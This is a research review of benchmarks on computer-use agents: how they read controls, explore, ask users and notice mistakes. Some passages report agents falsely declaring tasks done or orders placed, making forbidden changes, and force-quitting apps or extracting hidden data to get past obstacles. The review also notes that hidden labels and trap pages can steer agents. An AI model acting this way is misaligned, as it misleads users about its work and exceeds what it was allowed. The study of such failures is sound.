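Failed runs rarely show whether an agent misread a control because of its label, its appearance or its position. Researchers can investigate the cause by changing one of the three and checking whether the agent clicks on something else.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested how labels in a web page's code affect agents. Agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could reliably click content they had previously ignored after the researchers added image descriptions, off-screen text and markers that identify an element's role. Agents may therefore respond to off-screen labels that the person supervising them can't see.

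These labels were meant to be helpful, but an agent that depends on a label to recognise a button would probably follow a misleading one too. The result applies mainly to agents that read the page's code, as these did, because hidden text would make no difference to agents that receive only screenshots. All three models are also old by 2026 standards. Google's *Accessibility for agents* gives website developers similar advice, warning that a missing label can prevent an agent from completing a task, but it offers no measurements.

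*Don't Click That* (2026) deals with pages designed to deceive. It scores a click as 1 if it advances the user's task, 0 if it is harmless but irrelevant, and −1 if the agent falls into a trap. A "Continue" button may score 1 if it opens the article the user wants to read, and −1 if it leads to a subscription. The agent therefore has to use the rest of the page, as well as the label, to work out what the button will do.

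An agent can score −1 without misunderstanding the button. It may choose the largest, brightest button without considering what it does, or know that the button leads to a subscription and assume that subscribing is necessary. The instructions that accompany the scores warn about this kind of design, in which the trap is prominent and the safe option is in small grey text.

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) tests agents by changing the instruction instead of the page. A language model is given a screenshot and writes a request that contradicts it. The request might be to click a blue button when the button is red, add a second product to the cart when there is only one, or choose an item under $500 when the only one costs $842.03. The correct response is to stop and report failure.

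The red button is a useful test of whether an agent acts when the screen shows a reason not to. But an agent that clicks it may have misread its colour, or may have seen that it was red and decided that the user had made a mistake. The click alone can't distinguish these cases. A written explanation might, if it matches what the agent actually did.

Another approach is to swap the labels on two buttons and change nothing else. The first click would reveal little, since a careful person would also choose the wrong button. The next click would be more informative, because the agent would have seen that the button's action did not match its label.

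## Whether agents explore before they act

Choi and colleagues illustrate hidden operation blindness with an agent that needed a new bookmarks folder and pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar. In Chrome, right-clicking that bar opens a menu with an option to add a folder. An agent that tried a few menus would probably have found it.

The same keystroke could also be the start of a search, since the bar has to be visible before an agent can right-click it. The label doesn't record what the agent wrote or did next, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent was looking for the command or thought it had already found it. Some agents given this label may have opened a dozen menus and missed the right one, while others may have opened none.

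### What exploration looks like in a trajectory

The type of action is not enough to identify exploration, because the same step can serve another purpose.

| Action | What the agent may learn | When it is not exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the pointer over a control | Its name, or a short description | The agent clicks without taking a new screenshot |
| Opening a menu | Which commands it contains | The agent already knows which entry it wants |
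| Scrolling | Which controls lie further down | The agent is returning to a place it has seen |
| Opening a help page | What a control does and where to find it | The task itself is to open that page |

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies ideas from cybernetics to AI agents, recommends that an agent try low-risk actions, such as hovering and scrolling, before doing anything consequential. It also warns that an agent may treat "Confirm Delete" no differently from "Next". Clicking a button to see what happens is therefore a poor way to explore if the agent can't undo the result.

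Agents explore to some extent. The benchmark *OS-MAP* (2025) describes agents that looked through likely folders before moving or changing files, but also agents that clicked aimlessly in complex workflows. Exploration also takes time. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to make agents faster and cheaper, treats unguided exploration of unfamiliar software as wasteful. It favours exploration based on what the agent already has, such as a prediction of what the user wants or knowledge of which screen follows which. Rewarding short runs may therefore make agents explore less, although the survey doesn't test this.

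A failed run can contain a great deal of exploration or none. An agent may search every menu except the right one, or explore at the start of a run and then guess at the step that matters. The useful figure would be:

unexplored share = wrong actions with no relevant exploration before them / all wrong actions

None of the error analyses discussed here reports how often agents explore before taking a wrong action, though a count may exist elsewhere. To produce one, labellers would have to find each wrong action and decide whether anything earlier in the run could have informed it. For example, an agent that opens the File menu at step 2 learns nothing about a formatting option it misuses at step 30.

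Other published figures are relevant but don't establish whether agents explore before they act. Zhou and colleagues counted control-discovery failures, but their counts don't show whether the agent had looked for the control. *OSWorld 2.0* reports activity counts without linking them to the actions that went wrong.

### When the obvious route is blocked

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested what web agents do when the usual way of completing a task stops working. They built imitations of seven websites, including Gmail, Amazon and the trading site Robinhood, and ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a complication. A complication might be a near-copy of the right product, a hidden button, or a "Saved" message when the site has saved nothing. The user's instruction stayed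 the same, and a competent person could still complete the task. The researchers scored each run by what changed on the server.

Six of the agents read each page as text, in a filtered accessibility tree that gives every usable element a short identifier. Three other agents, called GUI-only, used the same models as three of those six but received only a screenshot of the page.

The complications lowered the text-based agents' pass rates by 22.9 percentage points on average. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's pass rates fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 points when they repeated the task immediately.

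The nine agents failed 3,469 runs that had a complication. A program sorted 3,037 of these using fixed rules based on features such as the last action and the longest series of identical actions. It left out the other 432, most of which ended without the agent declaring the task finished. The paper gives counts for the text-based agents and for all nine, so the GUI-only figures below are the difference between the two.

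| How the run failed | Text-based (1,841 runs) | GUI-only (1,196 runs) | All (3,037 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared finished with a required change missing, and used a word such as "saved" or "done" in its final reasoning | 61.6% | 26.8% | 47.9% |
| Declared finished with a required change missing, without such a word | 13.4% | 15.6% | 14.3% |
| Repeated one action at least five times in a row | 6.7% | 55.8% | 26.0% |
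| Ended within five steps without being declared finished | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Made the required changes and also a forbidden one | 17.9% | 0.5% | 11.1% |

Text-based agents usually stopped too soon, while GUI-only agents more often got stuck. Yin and colleagues conclude that GUI-only agents first need to get better at finding usable elements. The results on the normal sites support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of the tasks when it read the page as text and 28.1% when it saw only screenshots. The text version received the usable elements as a list, so it had less to search for.

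The conclusion is still an inference, because the program counted repeated actions, not failed searches. An agent that clicks the same place five times may have found the right button and missed it, or hit a button that the complication had disabled. The GUI-only agents also didn't see the error messages that the text-based agents received after a failed action, so they had less reason to try something else. One of the three, GPT-5.4 with screenshots, didn't fit the pattern and declared the task finished in 66% of its classified failures.

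The repetition rule may count some exploration as getting stuck. It compares the type of action and the element acted on, but scrolling has no such element, so five scrolls in a row down a long page could look like one action repeated five times.

#### Complications that call for exploration

Yin and colleagues labelled each complication with the main behaviour an agent needs to recover from it. One label is exploration, which they define as finding another way to act when the obvious path is blocked. This is narrower than exploring before a first attempt, but it shows what agents do when they can't simply carry on.

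On these tasks, the text-based agents' pass rates fell by only 7.2 points on average. This is weak evidence that the agents explore well, because they already did poorly on the same tasks without any complication, so their scores had less room to fall. Of the tasks an agent had solved on the normal site, it failed about a third once the obvious path was blocked, compared with about half for complications of all kinds. With fewer than 40 tasks in this group, the difference is uncertain.

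The text-based agents had 134 classified failures on exploration tasks. In 87 of them (65%), the agent declared the task finished with a required change missing. In another 34 (25%), it made the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone, and in the remaining 13 it repeated an action. So agents that couldn't take the obvious route usually did something else and stopped, rather than ending the run stuck.

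Only 27 of the 3,114 text-based runs with a complication reached the limit of 40 actions, so the agents were not short of actions either. But the classification does not show how they used them. The program first checks whether the agent declared the task finished, so a run in which the agent opened every menu before giving up would fall into the same category as one in which it opened none.

#### Two failed runs

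In one shopping task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value item among five-star home and kitchen products costing $50 to $100. The complication added several near-copies of the right product, including a "Pro Edition" with a fake discount. The agent sorted the list by rating and ordered the first result without comparing it with the others. Its final message described the wrong product as the highest-rated.

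Opening the product pages would have taken little effort, and according to Yin and colleagues, a close reading is enough to tell such copies from the original. But the agent did gather information by sorting the list, so a labeller who asked only whether the run contained any exploration would have to answer yes, even though the agent did nothing to distinguish the products before choosing one.

The agent searched more in the other run. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell the worst-performing investment in a portfolio and put the proceeds into the best. When the site returned an error, the agent switched to the advanced trading screen and later tried a different type of order. It had found another way to act, which is what Yin and colleagues mean by exploration. The site then showed the orders as pending, and after 22 steps the agent reported that it had placed both successfully, although neither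 trade had gone through.

Exploring more before placing the orders would not have helped, because the agent needed to check afterwards whether they had worked. The same applies to the fake confirmations that Yin and colleagues used in 504 of the text-based runs, 70% of which failed. The large share of runs that agents wrongly declared finished therefore partly reflects missing checks, and can't be used to estimate the share of actions taken without exploration.

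### Acting without reading the documentation

Reading the manual is a form of exploration that is easy to detect, because the agent has to open a web page. *DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 817 tasks for 20 desktop programs, using functions chosen because a model is unlikely to have memorized them. The agent first has 15 steps in a web browser to find the right page of the official documentation, then 50 steps to carry out the task.

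In some failed runs, the agent skipped the search and started on the task. Liu and colleagues call this error "Execute before Retrieval" and illustrate it with a task in the 3D program Blender that required a tool for cutting the outline of one object into another. They read a random sample of failed runs but report neither the size of the sample nor the number of runs with each error. They say the most prominent error was a different one, in which agents reached the documentation but not the part they needed.

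These agents had instructions to consult the documentation first, so skipping it is stronger evidence of a readiness to act than it would be in OSWorld, where nothing prompts the agent to look for a manual. But an agent that skips the documentation may still explore the program itself by hovering over buttons and opening menus, so even a full count of this error would not measure how often agents act without exploring.

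*DocOS* measures how often each agent ended its search on the right page. Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 42.2% of tasks, and the other five agents in the main comparison did so in 0% to 3.2%. An agent with a low figure may have skipped the search or got lost, and getting lost is the likelier explanation for most of the agents. Liu and colleagues also compared the address of the page each agent reached with the address of the right one. Four of the six agents matched about half of it on average, so they seem to have reached the right website in many runs. Aguvis-7B matched none of it, so it may never have searched, or never have loaded a relevant page.

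Giving agents the correct documentation raised their success rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points over working from memory. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the six agents, went from 16.7% to 18.0%. Lack of information about the software therefore can't be the main reason these agents fail. Zhou and colleagues found much the same for GPT-5.4.

On tasks that take a single step, most of the models nearly always succeeded with the documentation and often failed almost every time without it. The overall gain from documentation is small, so such tasks must be rare, but they suggest that reading helps when little else can go wrong. On longer tasks, an agent may read the instructions and still fail to apply them. For example, some agents failed to enter the required editing mode, so their later steps had no effect.

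All six models are small, with four to eight billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, found the right page slightly more often than the 8B version (45.7%) and completed 6.2% of tasks. *DocOS* has no results for the leading commercial models, which may be better at searching and at using what they find.

### Many steps on impossible subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* can be used to test whether agents explore, because some of its subgoals are impossible, such as choosing a menu option that the program doesn't have. An agent can discover that the option is missing only by looking for it, and one that gives up after a single step has hardly looked. A long run isn't necessarily thorough either, since an agent that takes 80 steps may have searched every menu or clicked the same button 80 times.

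Wang and colleagues report the average number of steps each model spent on a subgoal. The last column shows the average for impossible subgoals divided by the average for completed ones.

| Model | Completed subgoals | Impossible subgoals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.9 | 17.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 39.8 | 4.0 |
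| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 | 80.7 | 3.8 |

MiniMax M3 took about twice as many steps as Sonnet 5 on impossible subgoals, but it also took about twice as many on the subgoals it completed. The two models therefore persisted for about equally long relative to their usual pace.

They probably spent those steps differently. MiniMax M3 often misses the button it is aiming for, so many of its steps may have been retries of the same click. Sonnet 5 made progress with 88.0% of its clicks on feasible subgoals, so poor aim probably doesn't explain its 39.8 steps. It may have searched more menus or tried to work around the missing option. The averages don't show how either model spent its steps, because Wang and colleagues count exploratory and repeated steps alike.

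Wang and colleagues interpret the low figure for Opus 5 as quick recognition that a subgoal is impossible. It could also mean that the model gives up easily. Opus 5 spent only 10.5 steps on the feasible subgoals it failed to complete, compared with 28.7 for Sonnet 5, and it completed slightly fewer feasible subgoals overall (85.6% against 89.2%). But GPT-5.6-Sol stopped even sooner, after 8.2 steps, and completed 93.1%. Giving up early doesn't generally seem to make a model miss many subgoals, so Wang and colleagues' interpretation is at least plausible.

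Even Opus 5 sometimes kept acting without making progress. In one run, it took 59 steps unrelated to the goal. Steps like these would raise a step count, but it's hard to call them exploration.

*GUITester* (2026), which uses agents to look for software defects, describes a clearer case of persistence. When a control did not respond, the agents GUI-Owl and MAI-UI repeated the same action until the system ended the run. They could not tell a slow control from one that would never work.

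Researchers could separate the two kinds of long run by measuring how much an agent varies its actions:

variety = number of different pairs of action and target / number of steps

An agent that clicks one button 40 times has a variety of 1/40, or 0.025, while one that opens 30 different menus in 40 steps has a variety of at least 0.75. Yin and colleagues reduce each step to an action and a target to find repetitions, and they have released their runs, so variety would be easy to calculate for their text-based agents. An agent that clicks around aimlessly would also score highly, so someone would still have to read a sample of the runs to see whether it was looking for anything.

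## Whether agents ask the user

An agent can ask the user a question only if the software around it provides a way to do so. Many test suites, including the original OSWorld, don't, so they can't show whether an agent would have asked.

Even when the agent can ask, silence counts against it only if it lacks something that the user could supply. A useful measure would be:

asking rate = runs in which the agent asks before it commits / runs in which it lacks information that the user has

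Several studies give agents someone to ask, but only one of those discussed here supplies the numbers for this rate.

### Six tasks with a simulated user

In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates the user. One task is to apply for a DS-2019, the certificate that exchange visitors need for a US visa, but some of the required financial evidence is missing. The agent could have requested it with the ASK_USER command, but in the weaker runs it submitted an incomplete application instead. Clicking more accurately or understanding the form's buttons better would not have helped. *OSWorld 2.0* presents this as an example and doesn't report how many other runs failed in the same way.

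The researchers tagged only six of the 108 tasks as Proactive Interaction, meaning that the task calls for the agent to ask a question. They judged whether the agent handled the difficulty in each run, and they accepted workarounds that were consistent with the task, so the share of runs handled does not exactly measure how often agents asked. With six tasks per model, one run changes that share by about 17 percentage points, so a large difference between models could come from one or two runs.

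On these six tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 43.1. The researchers take this as a sign that Opus 4.7 is better at knowing when to pause and ask. But the scores are averages of partial credit and don't measure how often each model asked, so GPT-5.5 could have asked just as often and lost the points elsewhere. With only six tasks, the 8.9-point gap equals about half the credit for one task.

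Agents also kept going when they were stuck. In one run, an unexpected prompt appeared and the agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice, ignoring the document recovery warnings. The researchers reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for this kind of behaviour. In about a third, the agent bypassed the visible interface, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application. They conclude that these agents force their way past obstacles instead of pausing or asking for help. These figures don't show how often asking would have been better, since some bypasses may have been harmless shortcuts.

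### Three questions in 168 ambiguous runs

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) counted the questions agents asked users in *EGOUSEBENCH*. The agents operated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps while receiving video from a user's smart glasses. The user might look at a shelf and ask the agent to order "one like this", and the agent had to work out from the video which item the user meant.

In 28 of the tasks, the request fits more than one object. One user asks for the candy right next to a blue Airheads bag, which has a bag of Trolli on its left and one of Russell Stover on its right. The agent's instructions list asking a question as an available action. The agent's first question, however it is worded, gets a fixed reply that identifies the object, so the test measures whether the agent asks and not how well. Each question uses one of the agent's 20 steps.

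The table shows how six models performed when the video arrived while they worked. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers stated the target in writing and did not let the models ask questions.

| Model | Runs with a question | Successes | Successes with the target in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 of 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 28 | 21 | 28 |
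| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 1 of 28 | 20 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 28 | 14 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 28 | 11 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 of 28 | 16 | 26 |
| All | 3 of 168 | 105 | 163 |

The agents asked the user in fewer than 2% of the runs. When they received the whole recording in advance, they asked in four of 168 runs. They succeeded in six of the seven runs in which they asked.

The written target removed almost every failure, but asking the user might not have done the same, because the written target also spared the agent from recognising an object in a video. On the ambiguous tasks, average success was about 35 percentage points lower with video than with a written request. On other tasks in the benchmark, where the user revised the request but the target was not ambiguous in this way, it was about 18 points lower. As a rough estimate, half of the loss on the ambiguous tasks comes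 from the ambiguity and half from interpreting the video.

#### Successful guesses

An agent can pass the test by guessing correctly, so the success rate doesn't reveal most of the cases where an agent should have asked a question and didn't. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 successful runs by the first four models in the table to see what the agent knew when it chose. In 69 of them, at least two objects still fitted the request and required different choices on the website. The agent had received an answer in three runs and had enough evidence without one in another three. The last three were unclear.

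In the candy task, GPT-6.1 Terra asked which side the user meant, learned that it was the left, and ordered the Trolli. Gemini, Doubao and DeepSeek ordered the Trolli without asking, and all four runs passed.

When these four models didn't ask, they guessed fairly well. They succeeded in 75 of 109 runs (69%), while a random choice between two objects would be right half the time. They may have noticed some cue that favoured the intended object, such as its prominence in the scene. The successful guesses don't count as decisive wrong actions, but they show that an agent will often settle an open question by itself when it could easily have asked.

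#### Unresolved requests among the failures

The researchers also sorted failed runs by cause, using an AI judge first and a human reviewer for the cases the judge left open. They labeled 604 of the 807 failures by four of the models across three test conditions. The Intent category covers failures in which an agent commits to one reading of an unresolved request or keeps following a request the user has since changed. It accounts for 194 of the 604 labeled failures, or 32%. None of those 194 came from the condition with written targets.

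The 32% category also includes outdated requests, so at most 32% of the labelled failures involved an agent acting on an unresolved request. The figure would be a poor guide to how often agents act without asking, because the breakdown leaves out correct guesses.

#### Tasks that drew more questions

The same agents asked much more often in a set of longer tasks that combined ambiguous requests with changes of plan. Gemini obtained an answer in 26 of the 68 tasks where one was available (38%), and DeepSeek in nine (13%). The rates were almost the same in repeated runs of modified versions, at 38 out of 99 for Gemini and 15 out of 99 for DeepSeek.

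In one of these tasks, the user wanted a spare "preparation tool" and the next two ingredients that went into a salad. Gemini asked which tool, learned that it was the scale behind the cutting board, and ordered a scale. DeepSeek ordered a cutting board without asking. Both agents chose suitable ingredients.

Chen and colleagues don't explain why questions were more common here. One possible reason is that the agents had 30 steps instead of 20, so a question used a smaller share of them. Another is that a phrase such as "preparation tool" may be more obviously vague than "right next to". The 2% rate was measured on a particular set of tasks, so it shouldn't be read as a fixed trait of these models.

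### Requests from real users

Researchers wrote the ambiguous requests in both of these benchmarks. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, let users write their own. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual machines, and the user watched the recordings and voted for the better agent. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The agents could contact the user with a command named CALL_USER.

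The requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as a file's location. The researchers list asking for clarification too rarely as one of the agents' recurring failures. They report that agents that used only the graphical interface usually guessed at commands when unsure, and that the resulting errors compounded. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Operator did better, using CALL_USER to resolve the ambiguity.

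This is good evidence that the problem arises with ordinary requests as well as carefully built puzzles. The error analysis describes types of failure without counting them, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Wang and colleagues found that agents won votes more often when they asked one or two questions than when they asked more or none. This does not show that asking makes an agent better, because agents that ask may also be more capable in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers praise for its questions, led the overall ranking and gave a correct result in 52.0% of its votes. Repeated questions may also be a sign that a run is already going badly. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without the ability to ask.

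### What a question costs

A question interrupts the user, who may have handed over the task to avoid thinking about it. If the user has left the desk, the run has to wait. An agent that asked about every button would take longer than doing the job by hand. Users in *Computer Agent Arena* didn't consistently prefer the faster or shorter of two correct runs, so being asked about things the agent could have worked out may have bothered them more than the lost time.

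Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost to the user of answering. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p · L > c

The four models whose successes Chen and colleagues reviewed failed in 34 of the 109 ambiguous runs without a question, so the chance of a wrong guess was at most about 0.31. It was probably lower, because some of those runs failed for other reasons. At 0.31, asking is worthwhile if a wrong result would give the user more than about three times as much trouble as answering. Removing the wrong candy from a shopping cart takes a few seconds, so guessing may be sensible there, but a wrong visa application is far more trouble than a short reply.

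A benchmark should measure how often agents ask when the request is clear as well as when it is ambiguous, so that an agent can't score well by asking every time. *EGOUSEBENCH* could support this comparison, because agents can also ask in its unambiguous tasks, where the only reply is "Just what I asked for."

### Doubt about the request and doubt about a control

Most of these tests concern what the user wants. In the invented Preferences dialog from earlier in this report, the user has already asked for automatic saving. An agent unsure whether to tick "Save automatically every 10 minutes" or "Keep a backup copy when saving" needs to know what the two boxes do. It could ask the user, but the user may not know either. Hovering over the boxes or reading the help page would often be quicker and wouldn't interrupt anyone.

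The simulated users are poorly suited to answering questions about controls. The one in *OSWorld 2.0* has only the facts that the researchers gave it, so it could explain a button only if those facts covered it. The one in *EGOUSEBENCH* would answer a question about the website's menus with the same reply about the candy on the left. An agent has little to gain in either test from asking what a control does, and neither test measures whether it would ask. The users in *Computer Agent Arena* could have answered such questions, but the published analysis doesn't separate questions about controls from questions about the task.

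*ElderBench* also mainly concerns the request, since its largest group of failures includes agents that settled on one reading of a vague remark. One of the three categories in BLIND-ACT, a 2025 benchmark of 90 desktop tasks, covers assumptions that agents make when a request is ambiguous. The other two cover harmful or inappropriate actions that the context should have ruled out, and goals that are contradictory or impossible. Across the benchmark, nine models showed "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context, at an average rate of 80.8%. An agent facing an impossible goal can stop and report the problem, so this figure is not the rate at which agents failed to ask a necessary question, and it is even less useful as a measure of misread controls.

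Uncertainty about the software and uncertainty about what the user wants can be hard to separate in a real run. An agent that sees both "Archive" and "Delete" may lack information about whether archived messages remain searchable, which depends on the software, and whether the user wants to search them later, which only the user can answer. To classify a question the agent didn't ask, a labeller would have to decide which piece of information would have changed the agent's choice.

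### When user input repaired a run

Even if agents rarely ask the user questions, researchers can estimate how much answers would help by giving agents information they didn't ask for. Two studies did this, one with information about the expected result and the other with corrections from a person watching the screen.

#### Explaining the expected result

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran each OSWorld task three times to see how consistently agents succeed. They used a measure called Pass^k, which estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the task's score is

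C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The overall figure is the average over all tasks. With three runs, a task that the agent completes twice contributes 2/3 to Pass^1, the ordinary success rate, and nothing to Pass^3.

The researchers compared the original instructions with three alternatives. In the first, they rewrote the instructions beforehand to state the success criteria. In the second, an agent that failed could try again up to five times without an explanation. In the third, it could also try again, but a simulated user first explained how its work differed from the expected result. Each cell gives Pass^1, then Pass^3, in percent.

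| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Clearer instruction | 68.1 / 57.6 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 55.5 / 38.2 |
| Retries without explanation | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 62.3 / 49.6 |
| Retries with explanation | 73.0 / 63.2 | 77.4 / 70.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

Retries with an explanation worked best for all three models, but roughly half of the gain in ordinary success came from the retries alone. GPT-5 gained 6.9 points from extra attempts and another 8.5 when it also received explanations. Comparing only a single attempt with explained retries would therefore overstate the value of the user's input by about a factor of two.

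The clearer instructions raised GPT-5's success rate by 10.5 points, with no extra attempts. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which menus and controls to use, its success rate rose by only half a point. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that these agents gained more from instructions that specified exactly what result the test required than from instructions on where to click.

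A real user would probably help less than the simulated one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues based both the clearer instructions and the explanations on information from the scoring, so the agent learned what the test would check. A user who asks for a chart may not have decided on the details that a scoring script checks. The explanations also came after a failed attempt, which outside a test environment might have sent an email or overwritten a file. An agent that asked first would avoid this, but it would have to recognise beforehand which detail was unclear.

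#### Correcting the agent on the screen

In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested corrections that deal more directly with controls. Plover shows an agent's plan as a list of steps. A person can edit the steps, type advice or mark the right spot on a screenshot, and the agent then revises only the steps it hasn't done yet.

The researchers took 38 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed in earlier tests. Without help, Plover failed or only partly completed 26 of them. The paper's first author then supervised a new run of each of the 26 and stepped in where needed. Of these runs, 17 succeeded completely, six succeeded in part, and three failed. The 17 included all ten tasks that Plover had partly completed without help.

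The supervisor needed an average of 2.04 corrections per task, and each took less than 30 seconds, so the total was at most about a minute per task on average. That doesn't include the time spent watching the agent, which for an ordinary user could be more than the time spent correcting it.

Venkatesan and colleagues call the result an upper bound because the person who stepped in was an expert on the system. The study also had no second unaided run for comparison, so some of the 17 successes might have happened without the supervisor. When Plover first ran without help, it completed 12 of the original 38 tasks, though the earlier agent had failed them. At the same rate, another unaided run would have completed about eight of the remaining 26, but probably fewer, since these were the harder tasks. Plover can also detect by itself that a run is stuck and propose a new step, and this alone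 resolved the problem in three tasks.

The causes of the breakdowns help show whether the agent could have got the same help by asking. Some tasks had more than one cause.

| Cause | Tasks, of 26 |
|---|---|
| The run drifted away from the task | 12 |
| The agent misperceived elements on the screen | 7 |
| The agent acted on the wrong element despite a correct intention | 5 |
| The agent misread a dialog or the state of a document | 5 |
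| The agent lacked context, such as specialised input | 2 |

The supervisor resolved most of the perception and state errors with a sentence or a mark on the screenshot. In a typical correction, the supervisor told the agent to use the supplier dropdown on the left instead of the archived list. This kind of help suits an agent that has confused two controls, and it is the best evidence among these studies that a user can correct a misread interface in seconds.

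But the supervisor needed only information that was visible on the screen. In nearly all of these cases, the agent already had the information and had misread it or lost track of it. The supervisor helped mainly by noticing the mistake. An agent that is sure it has opened the right dropdown has no reason to ask about it, so an ASK_USER command would not have produced the same correction.

User input also could not always fix a run once several mistakes had built up. In four of the 12 runs that drifted, the drift began with a bad plan, and two of the three tasks that nobody could rescue were in this group. Venkatesan and colleagues suggest that such runs need help during planning, before the agent starts to act. If the agent asked the user at that stage, there would also be nothing to undo.

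## Whether agents show doubt or notice the mistake

An agent has not acted decisively if it writes that it is unsure before taking a wrong action. Admitting the mistake only afterwards does not make the action less decisive, but the agent may still be able to fix the mistake.

### Doubt that doesn't change the action

In the slide-transition task described earlier, an agent marked its guess at a menu entry "likely" and clicked anyway. Reading the menu in a new screenshot first would have taken about one extra step.

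Choi and colleagues also show the code two other versions of the agent wrote for this task. Both versions put the same comment on the click, "click the Slide Transition icon on the right", with no sign of doubt. One hit the icon, and the other missed it by about 270 pixels. Three clicks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a confident comment can accompany a hit or a miss.

Agents can also recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space. It then downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task and filled the disk.

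None of the failure breakdowns discussed so far reports how often agents hedge before a wrong action. A useful count would also have to cover correct actions, because agents may hedge before those too. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and it hedges before 20 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. A hedged action is then wrong 31% of the time, compared with 9% for an unhedged one, so hedging does signal a higher risk of error. But stopping the agent at every hedge would catch only a fifth of the wrong actions, and more than two-thirds of the stops would be unnecessary. In that case, a quick check such as hovering over the control would make more sense than asking the user each time.

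A separate model can flag doubtful actions when the agent doesn't. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model review proposed actions before the agent carried them out. The model had to reject an action if its target was missing or ambiguous on the screen, or if the action was risky without clear support from the instruction. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 88.7% of 200 sampled steps. Bu and colleagues used the verdicts to select training data, so the results don't show how many mistakes such a reviewer would prevent in a live run.

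### Placing an agent after a mistake

The main test by Bu and colleagues, called GUI-RobustEval, measures whether agents notice a mistake that has already happened. It uses about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs from 12 agents and turns them into 1,216 test cases:

1. Experts find the action that caused the failure and correct any unrelated mistakes before it.
2. The software restores the computer to its starting state. It then replays the corrected steps, the wrong action and up to five further steps.
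3. The agent under test receives this history in its own format and continues the task. It can use up to 50 steps, including the replayed ones.
4. The model Qwen3-VL-Plus reads the agent's first thought and judges whether it recognises the earlier error.

The awareness rate is the share of cases in which the agent recognises the error in that first thought. The recovery rate is the share in which it goes on to complete the task. The depth is the number of steps between the wrong action and the takeover, which can be 0, 1, 3 or 5.

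People agreed with the judge on 96% to 97% of cases in a sample of 200 that covered three agents. This is far higher than the agreement on causes of failure reported earlier, probably because the question is narrower and the answer is in the text. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, was also one of the agents tested and had the highest awareness rate. Bu and colleagues disclose that they work at Alibaba, which makes the model. However, people agreed with 97% of the model's verdicts on its own thoughts, so favouritism is unlikely to explain much of its lead.

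The table gives the results for the ten agents with a published awareness rate. In the Jedi-7B entry, GPT-5.1 plans the actions and a smaller model finds the controls on the screen. Bu and colleagues trained the two RoTS models on examples of recovery.

| Agent | Awareness | Recovery, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
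| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 63.9% | 54.9% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 32.1% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| RoTS-7B | 51.9% | 43.5% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 26.7% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
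| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% |

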